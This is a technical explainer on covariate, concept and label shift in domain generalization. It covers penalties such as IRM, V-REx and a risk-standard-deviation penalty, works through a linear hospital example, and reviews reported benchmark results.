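# Covariate shift and concept shift: what penalties across training environments assume

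## What changes between environments, and what the penalties compare

Covariate shift and concept shift are two ways in which the data a machine-learning model is used on can differ from its training data. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Under concept shift, that relation changes. Either can happen when people train a model on records from some hospitals, or on images from some wildlife cameras, and then use it at others. Researchers in domain generalization, the field that studies this problem, use data from several known sources to train a model that they want to do well on sources nobody has collected data from yet. Many of their methods train on all the known sources together and add a penalty when some measured property of the model, such as its error, differs between sources.

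Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that the general task, keeping the worst error low over every possible source, has no solution unless one restricts how the sources may differ. Each penalty amounts to an assumption about how the sources differ, and a penalty that suits one kind of change may be useless or harmful under another. Matching penalties to kinds of change requires exact definitions and a case small enough to solve by hand.

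### Environments, risks and kinds of shift

An *environment*, which many papers call a "domain", is one source of data with its own joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs X and labels Y. For example, a hospital is an environment. X might be a patient's age, history and scan, and Y the diagnosis. The hospital's patients, machines and practices together determine how often each combination occurs. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note that environments can also differ in time, experimental conditions or outside interventions. They object to the common practice of shuffling all the data together before training, because a shuffled dataset no longer shows which relations held in every environment and which held in only one.

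The *risk* of a model in an environment is its expected loss there. If a model estimates disease severity and the loss is squared error, its risk at a hospital is the mean squared error over that hospital's patients. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the records from all the hospitals and picks the model with the lowest average loss. This minimizes the average of the hospitals' risks, weighted by the number of records from each hospital.

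*Covariate shift* means that P(X) differs between environments while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, one hospital serves a retirement town and another serves a university. Their patients differ in age, but a seventy-year-old with a given history and scan has the same chance of disease at both.

*Concept shift* means that P(Y|X) differs between environments. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, fitted only to people who complained of chest pain. Selecting people this way changes the relation between the two measurements, so the model overestimates cholesterol at any given blood pressure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the terms "covariate shift" and "concept shift" in the same sense and allows both shifts to occur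 together.

*Label shift* means that P(Y) differs between environments while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose that 10% of patients at a district hospital have a disease, compared with 50% at a referral centre, and that at both places a certain sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign is sick with probability 0.31 at the district hospital and 0.80 at the centre. The share of all patients who show the sign also differs, at 26% and 50% respectively. Label shift therefore changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so anyone who classifies shifts by those two distributions alone will count it as a mixture of covariate shift and concept shift.

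### Splitting the total shift

Information theory gives covariate and concept shift a common unit. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits that knowledge of A gives, on average, about B, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Write E for the environment that a record came from. The total shift is then I(XY;E), the information that a record's inputs and label together carry about its source, and

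I(XY;E) = I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X).

The mutual information I(X,Y;E) is the sum of I(X;E), which measures covariate shift, and I(Y;E|X), which measures concept shift. To prove this, factor the joint probability as P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x), both within each environment and in the pooled data. The logarithm of P(x,y|e)/P(x,y) then equals the logarithm of P(x|e)/P(x) plus the logarithm of P(y|x,e)/P(y|x), and averaging over the data gives the identity. Federici and colleagues state it for an environment variable with two values, training and test. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) extends it to any collection of environments.

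For the district hospital and the referral centre, with equally many patients from each, the total shift is 0.147 bits, of which 0.045 are covariate shift and 0.102 are concept shift. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* proves that any single predictor must diverge from the environments' own P(Y|X), on average, by at least I(Y;E|X), which is the concept shift. A model that sees only the sign must therefore lose at least 0.102 bits per patient compared with a pair of models fitted to the two hospitals separately, however many records it is trained on. Federici and colleagues derive a similar lower bound on the sum of training and test error. Covariate shift alone imposes no such bound. If P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, one model can match it in all of them, although a model with limited capacity and training data may not.

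There are other ways to divide the total. *When Shift Happens* (2025) considers the case where some inputs cause the label and others result from it. It splits the information that a prediction carries about the label into separate terms for label shift, feature shift and concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that existing theory can leave the concept term ill-defined. For example, if no patient over eighty ever enters one of the hospitals, P(Y|X) is undefined there for such patients and cannot be compared with its value elsewhere. The 2026 paper instead uses optimal transport, a way of matching one distribution to another at the least total cost of moving probability between them. It pairs inputs across the two environments and then compares the label distributions of the paired inputs. The plain identity is enough when every input can occur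 in every environment, as in the linear example below.

### The split depends on which variables one records

The identity holds for whatever X happens to contain, and a different choice of X gives a different split. Federici and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the input has two parts, X1 and X2, and in which

0 = I(Y;E|X1) ≤ I(Y;E|X1X2) ≤ I(Y;E|X2).

An analyst who records only X1 finds no concept shift. One who records both X1 and X2 may find some, and one who records only X2 may find more. Whether the relation between inputs and labels differs between two hospitals therefore depends on which variables are recorded as much as on the hospitals.

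In this graph X1 is an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the label, P(Y|feature), is the same in every environment. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes from one environment to another. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, write the joint distribution in environment e as

P_e(X,Y) = P_e(X_inv) · P(Y|X_inv) · P_e(X_spu|Y),

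where X_inv stands for the invariant features and X_spu for the spurious ones. Only the factors with the subscript e may change. Their example is smoking and lung cancer: whether a patient smokes bears directly on the diagnosis, and it does so in the same way at each hospital. Add to the record a reading from a machine that each laboratory calibrates in its own way, and P_e(X_spu|Y) changes. By Bayes' rule the full P(Y|X) will in general change with it, although P(Y|X_inv) has not moved at all.

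The remaining factor, P_e(X_inv), can also change between environments. For example, one hospital may have many smokers among its patients and another few. Wong and colleagues call this *invariant covariate shift*. They think it is a more realistic assumption than ordinary covariate shift, which would require the chance of disease given every recorded demographic detail to be the same at all hospitals. Invariant covariate shift is also a reason not to force the learned features to have the same distribution everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues reject that approach because the distribution of the true causal feature can itself differ between environments. Requiring equal distributions would penalize the difference in smoking rates and push the model away from the one feature it should keep.

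### What the penalties compare

The methods share a common form. Training minimizes

average risk + λ × penalty,

where λ is a weight that the user sets. (Some papers sum the risks instead of averaging them, which only rescales λ.) With λ = 0 the method is ERM. As λ grows, training drives the penalty towards zero and accepts a higher average risk in exchange. The families differ in what goes into the penalty:

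- Risk-variance penalties compare the model's risks, one number per environment, and V-REx, the best-known of them, penalizes the variance of those numbers.
- Gradient penalties compare the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, either their averages in each environment or, in the method called Fishr, their variance from example to example.
- Bottleneck penalties make no comparison between environments at all, and charge instead for the information, entropy or variance in the model's internal representation of the input.

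Federici and colleagues argue that the bottleneck penalty discards features without using any information about environments, so it can remove the invariant feature and leave more concept shift than before. They argue that discarding some features is necessary when concept shift exists, but not sufficient.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) requires that a single classifier on top of the features be the best one in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, Arjovsky and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the conditional mean E[Y|features] being the same across environments at all feature values the environments share. The exact requirement is hard to optimize, so in practice people use IRMv1, which replaces it with a penalty on the size of a gradient in each environment.

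Equal risks and equal conditional means are different conditions. A model can predict the right mean everywhere and still make larger errors where the labels are noisier. A model can also have equal risks in two environments because differences in one source of error offset differences in another.

### A linear example

The smallest example that can show these differences has one cause and one effect of the label:

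X1 = N1, Y = X1 + NY, X2 = Y + N2.

The noises N1, NY and N2 are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances s1², sY² and s2². In a hospital, for example, X1 might be a patient's exposure to tobacco, measured relative to the average, Y the severity of a disease, and X2 a laboratory reading that depends on the disease. Then s1² is the variance of exposure among patients, sY² is the variance in severity due to everything other than exposure, and s2² is the variance of the laboratory's measurement error.

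When Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the example, they gave N1 and NY the same variance, 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second, and fixed s2² at 1. A least-squares regression of Y on X1 alone gives X1 a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Adding X2 to the regression gives X2 a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Eastwood and colleagues let each of the three variances change separately, so one kind of shift can be studied at a time.

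Take a linear predictor aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations above, its error is

aX1 + bX2 − Y = (a+b−1)N1 + (b−1)NY + bN2.

Because the noises are independent with mean zero, the cross terms vanish when one squares this and takes the expectation, and the risk under squared error is

R(a,b) = (a+b−1)²s1² + (b−1)²sY² + b²s2².

The *causal predictor* is the best predictor that uses only the causes of the label, here a = 1 and b = 0. Its risk is sY² for any s1² and s2². Every predictor with b ≠ 0 has a risk that grows without limit as s2² grows, which is the argument for using the causal predictor when we know nothing about future laboratories.

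ERM on equally large environments minimizes the same formula with each variance replaced by its average over the environments. The term in s1² disappears if a = 1 − b, and no other choice of a does better. What remains is (1−b)²sY² + b²s2², which is smallest at

b = sY² / (sY² + s2²),

with average variances on the right. ERM thus relies on the laboratory reading to the extent that unexplained severity is large compared with laboratory error.

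Four pairs of training environments cover the main kinds of shift. Variances that the table does not name equal 1 in both environments.

| Pair | From first to second environment | X1 | Y given X1 | X2 given Y | Y given X1 and X2 | Causal (a, b) | ERM (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s1²: 1 to 4 | changes | same | same | same | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | s2²: 1 to 4 | same | same | changes | changes | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.29 |
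| C | sY²: 1 to 4 | same | changes | same | changes | 1, 0 | 0.29, 0.71 |
| D | s1²: 1 to 4; s2²: 4 to 1 | changes | same | changes | changes | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.29 |

Pair A is pure covariate shift because exposure varies more among patients at the second hospital, but the best prediction from X1 and X2 is the same at both. ERM learns this predictor, which has a risk of 0.5 in each environment. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 in each, so a method that forces b to zero doubles the risk and gains nothing unless the laboratories change later. Whether a pair shows covariate shift or concept shift also depends on which variables are recorded. If only X2 is available, the slope of Y on X2 is 2/3 at the first hospital and 5/6 at the second, so the same pair shows concept shift.

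In pair B the second laboratory is noisier. The best weights (a, b) are 0.5 and 0.5 at the first hospital and 0.8 and 0.2 at the second, so P(Y|X) changes, through the effect X2. P(X) changes too, since the variance of X2 goes from 3 to 6, so the shift is mixed, but the concept part is what matters for the choice of weights. ERM's compromise weights give risks of 0.59 and 0.84, both lower than the causal predictor's risk of 1. The training environments alone therefore give no reason to prefer the causal predictor, and at a new hospital ERM still does better as long as s2² stays below 6. At s2² = 100, however, the ERM risk is 8.7 and the causal risk is still 1. Anyone who uses a penalty to remove X2 in a case like pair B is assuming that future shifts will go well beyond those in the training data.

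Pair C has *environment-dependent noise*, because unrecorded factors influence severity more at the second hospital. The mean of Y given X1 is X1 at both hospitals, but the variance around that mean is 1 at the first and 4 at the second. P(Y|X1) therefore differs between the hospitals, so X1 is not an invariant feature by the strict definition, and the factorization of Wong and colleagues does not hold. X1 still meets IRM's conditional-mean standard. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 at the first hospital and 4 at the second, so a penalty on unequal risks penalizes it even though its coefficient is equally correct at both. ERM moves in the opposite direction from pair B and puts most of its weight on X2, because the laboratory reading reflects the unrecorded factors that X1 misses.

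In pair D, the second hospital has more varied patients and a better laboratory. ERM gives the same weights as in pair B because the average of s2² is 2.5 in both pairs and s1² does not affect the ERM solution. But for predictors with a + b ≠ 1, the greater spread of X1 raises the risk at the second hospital while the larger laboratory error raises it at the first, and the two differences can cancel. Pair D can also mislead someone who records only X2. They would find a variance of 6 at both hospitals, and so no covariate shift, even though the slope of Y on X2 rises from 1/3 to 5/6.

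None of the four pairs is label shift, which requires the distribution of the inputs given the label to stay fixed. In pairs A, C and D, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, but the distribution of X1 given Y also changes.

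## Penalties on unequal risks

If one hospital's laboratory is noisier than another's, any predictor that uses its readings will have a higher risk there, so a difference in risk between hospitals can show that a model relies on something that changes between them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) introduces two training objectives based on this idea, minimax REx and V-REx. Both objectives assume that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments do, but possibly by much more.

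### The two objectives

Minimax REx extends an older method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the largest of the training risks instead of their average. Group DRO also covers every mixture of the training environments. If a new hospital's patients are a mixture, 30% like those of one training hospital and 70% like those of another, the model's risk there is the average of the two risks with those weights, and this cannot exceed the larger one. Such an average, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, is a *convex* combination. An *affine* combination also has weights that sum to 1, but some of them may be negative, so it can go beyond the training environments as well as between them. Minimax REx minimizes the largest affine combination of the training risks,

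max Σ w_e R_e, where Σ w_e = 1 and every w_e ≥ w_min,

and the user sets the lower limit w_min. The maximum puts weight w_min on every environment except the one with the largest risk. For m environments it therefore equals

(1 − m·w_min) × largest risk + w_min × sum of the risks.

Setting w_min = 1/m gives the plain average of the risks, as in ERM with equally large environments, and setting w_min = 0 gives group DRO. As w_min goes to minus infinity, the penalty on any difference between the risks grows without bound.

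In pair B, s2² is 1 at the first hospital and 4 at the second. The risk in the linear example is linear in the three variances, so combining the two training risks with weights w1 and w2 gives the risk at a hospital where s2² = w1 + 4w2. Convex combinations reach only values between 1 and 4, and negative weights extend this range. With w_min = −1, the weights can be −1 and 2, which gives s2² = 7. Reaching s2² = 100 requires w_min = −32. Because the second hospital's risk is never lower than the first's, minimax REx here gives the same predictor as ERM on data from a single hospital where s2² = 4 − 3w_min. The weight b on the laboratory reading is 0.2 for group DRO, 0.125 for minimax REx with w_min = −1, and 0.01 with w_min = −32.

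Some affine combinations don't correspond to any possible environment. Weights of 2 and −1 in pair B would give the laboratory a variance of −2. Krueger and colleagues point out that, more generally, the combined distribution may give some inputs a negative probability. They leave open how this affects the optimization.

V-REx replaces the maximum with a variance:

average risk + λ × Var(R_1, …, R_m).

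This variance is half the mean squared difference between risks, taken over all ordered pairs of environments. With two environments, minimax REx penalizes the absolute difference between the risks and V-REx penalizes the squared difference. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than minimax REx, possibly because its gradient changes smoothly as the risks approach each other. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) restates V-REx with the mean and variance taken over any probability distribution on environments, which allows infinitely many environments and unequal weights.

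Both objectives can raise the risk at the hospital where the model does best, if that narrows the gap. Fairness researchers had already proposed penalizing the difference in risk between groups such as men and women. Their goal is equal risk on the training groups, whereas Krueger and colleagues use it to find predictors that keep working elsewhere.

### When equal risks identify the causes

Equal risks lead to the causal predictor under three conditions, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* states before its two theorems:

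- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- Environments differ only through interventions on the inputs. An intervention changes how some input comes about, and the process that produces the label from its causes stays the same.
- The label is equally hard to predict at every input, so that the lowest achievable expected loss is the same for all of them.

The third condition is needed because even a correct predictor has unequal risks if some environments contain more of the hard cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove a related result for images whose label depends only on core factors, such as the shape of an animal. The expected loss of a predictor that relies only on these factors still depends on how often each of their values occurs. Its risk can therefore change under invariant covariate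 shift even though its predictions are as good as possible everywhere. If the noise is equal at every input, the true causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, but a predictor that is still wrong at some inputs may not.

The first theorem covers linear models with squared error. Suppose the training set includes, for each input variable, three environments, each with that variable fixed by intervention at a different value. Then a linear predictor with equal risks in all of these environments must have the causal coefficients.

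The proof looks at the prediction error. Let γ_i be the true coefficient of X_i in the equation for Y, which is zero unless X_i is a cause, and let β_i be the predictor's coefficient. The error is the sum of the terms (γ_i − β_i)X_i plus the label noise. Suppose some coefficients are wrong, and let X_j be the last variable in causal order that has a wrong one. Write α for γ_j − β_j and S for the rest of the error. Fixing X_j at a value x does not affect S, because any variable that X_j influences has the right coefficient and so drops out of the error. The risk is then

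α²x² + 2αx·E[S] + E[S²].

A quadratic in x takes any given value at most twice, so three different settings of X_j cannot all give the same risk unless α = 0. But α = 0 contradicts the assumption that β_j was wrong.

In the linear example, suppose the laboratory reports the same number x for every patient, regardless of disease. The risk of aX1 + bX2 becomes (a−1)²s1² + sY² + b²x². Reports of 1 and −1 give equal risks for every b, so comparing these two environments doesn't constrain b. In a third environment with a report of 2, the risk is higher by 3b², and only b = 0 removes the difference. Fixing the patients' exposure at several values then gives a = 1 in the same way.

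The theorem requires three environments per input, or 300 for a model with 100 inputs. Each environment must also change one variable by a known kind of intervention, whereas two real hospitals usually differ in many ways at once. An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, requires the whole distribution of the errors to be the same in every environment, but Krueger and colleagues show that equal mean squared errors are enough, given these interventions.

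The second theorem drops the linearity assumption and allows any predictor that outputs a probability distribution over labels. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution minimizes its expected value. Among predictors whose risks are equal under all possible interventions on the inputs, the causal one has the lowest risk. If another predictor differs from it at some input x, that predictor has a higher risk in an environment where every input equals x. The argument uses infinitely many environments, and the paper offers the theorem only as insight into how equal risks relate to causation. ERM has no such guarantee even with infinitely many environments, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each.

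### Pairs A, B and D in the limit

Two training environments give one equation, R_1 = R_2, for the two unknowns a and b. As λ goes to infinity, V-REx selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those that satisfy this equation. The table shows the result for three of the pairs. Its last column gives the risk at a new hospital where s2² = 100 and the other variances are 1.

| Pair | Predictors with equal risks | V-REx (a, b) | V-REx risks | ERM risks | V-REx risk at s2² = 100 |
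|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a + b = 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 25.3 |
| B | b = 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.59, 0.84 | 1 |
| D | a = 1 or a + 2b = 1 | 1, 1/6 or 2/3, 1/6 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.84, 0.59 | 3.5 |

In pair A the difference between the risks is 3(a+b−1)², which is zero on the line a + b = 1. The ERM solution lies on this line, so V-REx gives the ERM predictor for every λ, and X2 keeps half the weight. This predictor is the best one for any hospital whose laboratory is as good as those of the training hospitals. But the two laboratories in pair A do not differ, so the penalty cannot detect that X2 is fragile, and the predictor fails badly when the laboratory error grows. The theorem does not apply because no training environment intervenes on X2.

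In pair B the difference is 3b², so equal risks require b = 0. The best remaining choice is a = 1, the causal predictor. With V-REx, the risk is higher at both training hospitals but no longer depends on the laboratory. Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for general coefficients in the linear model.

In pair D the second risk minus the first is 3(a+b−1)² − 3b², which is zero when a + b − 1 equals b or −b. These conditions define two lines in the plane of a and b that cross at the causal predictor, where b = 0. On both lines the common risk is 6b² − 2b + 1, which falls from 1 at the causal predictor to a minimum of 5/6, or about 0.83, at b = 1/6. The causal predictor also has zero penalty, but its risk is higher, so V-REx selects one of the two points with b = 1/6.

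With s_Y² = 1, both of those predictors have the risk

(25 + s1² + s2²)/36.

The sum s1² + s2² is 5 at both training hospitals and along the whole line through them, including beyond the training data. The predictors have exactly the robustness that affine combinations guarantee, but only on that line. If exposure stays at its first value and the laboratory alone gets worse, the risk rises, and it exceeds that of the causal predictor once s1² + s2² is above 11. Comparing whole distributions of errors would not expose the problem, since the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance at both hospitals. Adding a third training hospital with s1² = s2² = 1 would expose it. The risk there differs from the first hospital's by 3b², so equal risks again require b = 0, and the comparison with the second hospital then gives a = 1.

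### The strength of the penalty

In practice λ is finite, and in pair B V-REx removes X2 only slowly as λ grows. The difference in risk is proportional to b², so the variance is proportional to b⁴ and is almost flat near b = 0. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, propose penalizing the standard deviation of the risks instead:

average risk + λ × (standard deviation of the risks).

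With two training environments, this is the same as minimax REx with λ = 1 − 2w_min. In pair B, the penalty is now proportional to b², and the best predictor has b = 1/(3.5 + 1.5λ). The table compares the two penalties in pair B.

| λ | V-REx: b | V-REx: risk at s2² = 100 | Standard deviation: b | Standard deviation: risk at s2² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 8.67 | 0.286 | 8.67 |
| 1 | 0.262 | 7.43 | 0.200 | 4.64 |
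| 10 | 0.193 | 4.38 | 0.054 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 2.02 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 1000 | 0.056 | 1.21 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

When λ is large, reducing b by a factor of ten requires multiplying λ by a thousand if the penalty is the variance of the risks, and by ten if it is the standard deviation. Switching to the standard deviation does not help in pair D, because the risks of the two misleading predictors have zero variance and therefore zero standard deviation, so neither predictor is penalized.

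With more than two environments, the correspondence is looser. Xie and colleagues show that, for a given model and dataset, some value of λ makes their objective equal to that of minimax REx. They also show that their objective bounds every affine combination of the risks whose weights lie within a distance, set by λ, of equal weights.

Xie and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing λ. They treat the n training environments as random draws from a population of environments and apply the central limit theorem to the average training risk. For a fixed model, the probability that the objective exceeds the population's average risk approaches Φ(√n·λ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To make this probability 97.5% with three environments, λ must be 1.96/√3, or about 1.13. Three environments are very few for the central limit theorem to be relied on,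 and the derivation assumes a fixed model, whereas training chooses the model to make the objective small. The rule also concerns only the average risk over hospitals like those in the training set. At this λ, b in pair B is still 0.19, and the risk at s2² = 100 is 4.4.

### Pure covariate shift

Pair A gave V-REx no advantage over ERM, and for models that can represent the true P(Y|X) there is a general reason. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study covariate shift between one training distribution and one test distribution. They call a model class *well-specified* if it contains the true P(Y|X). Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-probability of the label as the loss, and for Gaussian noise of constant variance it amounts to least squares. For a large set of well-specified parametric problems,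 they prove that its excess risk on the test distribution is, up to a logarithmic factor, at most of the order of

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

where n is the number of training records and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the training and test inputs. Fisher information measures how precisely a record determines the model's parameters. The bound holds once n passes a threshold, and it does not require the ratio of test to training probabilities to be bounded.

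For pair A, the trace is 2 when training and test inputs have the same distribution. It rises to 5 when the model is trained at the first hospital and tested at the second, because exposure varies more among the second hospital's patients and errors in the coefficients matter more. In the opposite direction it is 1.25, so a model tested at the first hospital does better if it was trained at the second than if it was trained at the first. Covariate shift therefore changes how many records are needed, but the excess risk still goes to zero as the number of records grows.

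Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for any algorithm, so no other method can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. We can apply this result to V-REx by treating the pooled hospitals as the training distribution. Under pure covariate shift, knowing which hospital a patient came from adds no information about the label once the inputs are known, so a penalty that compares hospitals has no extra information to use. If the noise also depends on the input, the penalty can move the model away from the correct one.

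Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood is no longer optimal for misspecified models, which cannot represent P(Y|X). For these models, weighting each training record by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability is minimax optimal in certain cases. In domain generalization, however, nobody has the test-environment data needed to compute the weights. Maximum likelihood is also not optimal for every flexible model class, since earlier work cited by Ge and colleagues proved that unweighted training is suboptimal under covariate shift for some nonparametric models.

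A limited model must make larger errors on some inputs than on others, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives an example in which equal risks change how it distributes them. Inputs are of two kinds, costly and cheap, and a fraction q of them are costly. The model should name the kind but is so limited that it answers "cheap" with the same probability p for every input. Calling a cheap input costly incurs a loss of 2, and calling a costly input cheap incurs a loss of 4. The risk is therefore

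2(1−p)(1−q) + 4pq.

The environments differ only in q, so the shift between them is pure covariate shift. Two environments with different values of q have equal risks only if p = 1/3, and the risk is then 4/3 for every q. No p gives a lower worst-case risk.

Suppose q is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.3 in the other. ERM always answers "cheap", with risks of 0.4 and 1.2. Group DRO gives the same answer, because even the worst training environment has mostly cheap inputs. In a new environment where 90% of inputs are costly, the ERM model has a risk of 3.6, compared with 1.33 for REx. But the ERM model has lower risk than REx when fewer than a third of inputs are costly.

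The linear example has the same trade-off if the model can use only X2. In pair A, ERM then gives X2 a coefficient of 0.78, with risks of 0.70 and 0.85. Equal risks require a coefficient of 1, which gives a risk of 1 at both hospitals and at any other value of s1². V-REx is therefore worse than ERM at both training hospitals and better only at hospitals where s1² exceeds 7.

### Experiments on coloured digits

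Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST, an image counterpart of pair B. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. Green digits have an 80% chance of being labelled 5–9 in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape during training, but the relation between colour and label reverses at test time.

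Krueger and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Minimax REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The three methods that penalize differences lose about 16 points of training accuracy and gain about 50 points at test. The difference between V-REx and IRM is within IRM's reported uncertainty of 2.5 points. Group DRO fails because relying on colour gives a lower risk than relying on shape, even in the worse of the two training environments. According to the caption of the original table, some of its results come from tuning on the test set, and the REx runs use the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM. The comparison therefore shows that V-REx can find a shape-based predictor, but not that someone without test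 data would find it.

Krueger and colleagues then added covariate shift to the same task in three ways. They changed the balance between digits 0–4 and 5–9, the balance between particular digits within each class, or the frequency of two versions of each colour. The first change also alters the class frequencies. A parameter p sets the imbalance, from none at p = 0.5 to training environments with no overlap at p = 0. V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM under all three changes, with the original settings and three runs each.

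A search over 340 random combinations of hyperparameters for each value of p tested whether poor settings explained IRM's results. At strong imbalance, none of the combinations for IRM beat chance on the test environment. For V-REx, 4.4% did under class imbalance (p = 0.1), 23.7% under digit imbalance (p = 0.1) and 2.0% under colour imbalance (p = 0.2). This is evidence that V-REx tolerates covariate shift better than IRM, but 2.0% is only about 7 combinations, and the successful combinations were identified by their test accuracy. At weak imbalance, more combinations work for IRM than for V-REx. V-REx more often produces a degenerate rule there, such as predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests, which does better at test than in training.

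Xie and colleagues found the same kind of rule when they gave models almost no incentive to predict well. They trained the models to have approximately equal risks, at a level they raised during training. The best accuracy was almost the same whether or not the digits were informative, so the models were ignoring shape. One saved model predicted the label that the colour indicated, and a later one predicted the opposite label. Equalising the risks led models to use the digit's shape only when the average risk was also low.

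Krueger and colleagues report that raising the penalty weight after roughly 100 passes through the data works best. A strong penalty before the network has learned useful features pushes it towards a constant prediction. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorized the training images, so its risks are all close to zero and so is their variance. Given enough training time, ERM drove both the V-REx and the IRMv1 penalties down on Colored MNIST, although neither was part of its objective. Small differences in training risk are therefore no evidence that a large network has learned the invariant feature.

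### Experiments on control tasks and photographs

Krueger and colleagues did no tuning on the tasks they report in their control experiments. They modified simulated robotics tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite so that an agent sees its state with added noise, together with clean copies of one or two components of the state. They multiplied the copies by a factor of 1 or 2 in training and 3 at test. The copies help the agent predict rewards, but their relation to the reward changes with the factor. They chose the penalty weight and schedule on a third task, then ran each method ten times on a walking task and a finger-spinning task. V-REx did better than IRM and ERM on both. The test factor of 3 extends the change from 1 to 2 in training, which is the kind of shift that risk extrapolation assumes.

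Results on DomainBed, a suite of domain generalization benchmarks, are much closer. Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on the four DomainBed datasets that take the least compute, and chose models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
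| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

V-REx beats ERM by at most half a point and trails it by 0.8 points on OfficeHome. Most of these differences are no larger than the reported uncertainties. Even on Colored MNIST, its large advantage has disappeared. The two evaluations are not identical, but a likely reason is that models were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, where a model that uses colour scores well.

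In an earlier comparison in the same paper, V-REx had a smaller lead over ERM on a dataset whose test data wasn't used for tuning. On the photographs of VLCS, with settings chosen by test accuracy, V-REx averaged 73.3% and ERM 71.6%. With the same settings on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they averaged 71.1% and 70.6%. The datasets also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

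Xie and colleagues also used PACS and VLCS, and scored each model by its accuracy in the worst of the four environments. They report the best score reached at any point in training, and picking it again uses test data. With λ = 1.13, the standard-deviation penalty scores 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than ERM on PACS, but results typically vary by 1 to 2 points between runs. On VLCS it scores higher than ERM in three cases and lower in one. Raising λ to 100 lowers accuracy on PACS for both penalties. For example, V-REx's result in the sketch column falls from 82.2% at λ = 1 to 77.7%.

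## Uneven label noise and the reweighted risk penalty

The theorems behind V-REx assume that the label is equally hard to predict in every environment. This assumption can easily fail across hospitals, since one hospital may treat more patients whose disease depends on unrecorded factors, or more patients of a kind that doctors often misdiagnose. A penalty on unequal risks then pushes training away from the correct predictor.

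Label noise can be environment-dependent, as in pair C, or *input-dependent*, meaning it is larger for some inputs than for others but follows the same rule in every environment. Papers call both kinds "heteroskedastic". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that Arjovsky and colleagues use the word for noise that varies between environments, while in statistics it usually means noise that varies between inputs.

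### Noise that differs between environments

In pair C, the variance due to unrecorded factors, sY², rises from 1 to 4. The second risk minus the first is 3(b−1)², so the risks are equal only if b = 1. The risk is then a²s1² + s2², which is smallest at a = 0. In the limit of large λ, V-REx therefore gives no weight to exposure, the cause of severity, and predicts that severity equals the laboratory reading, which is an effect of severity.

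The table compares this predictor with the other two. The last two columns give the risk at a new hospital where one variance is 100 and the others are 1.

| Predictor | a, b | Training risks | Risk at sY² = 100 | Risk at s2² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 100 | 1 |
| ERM | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.59, 0.84 | 8.7 | 51 |
| V-REx | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |

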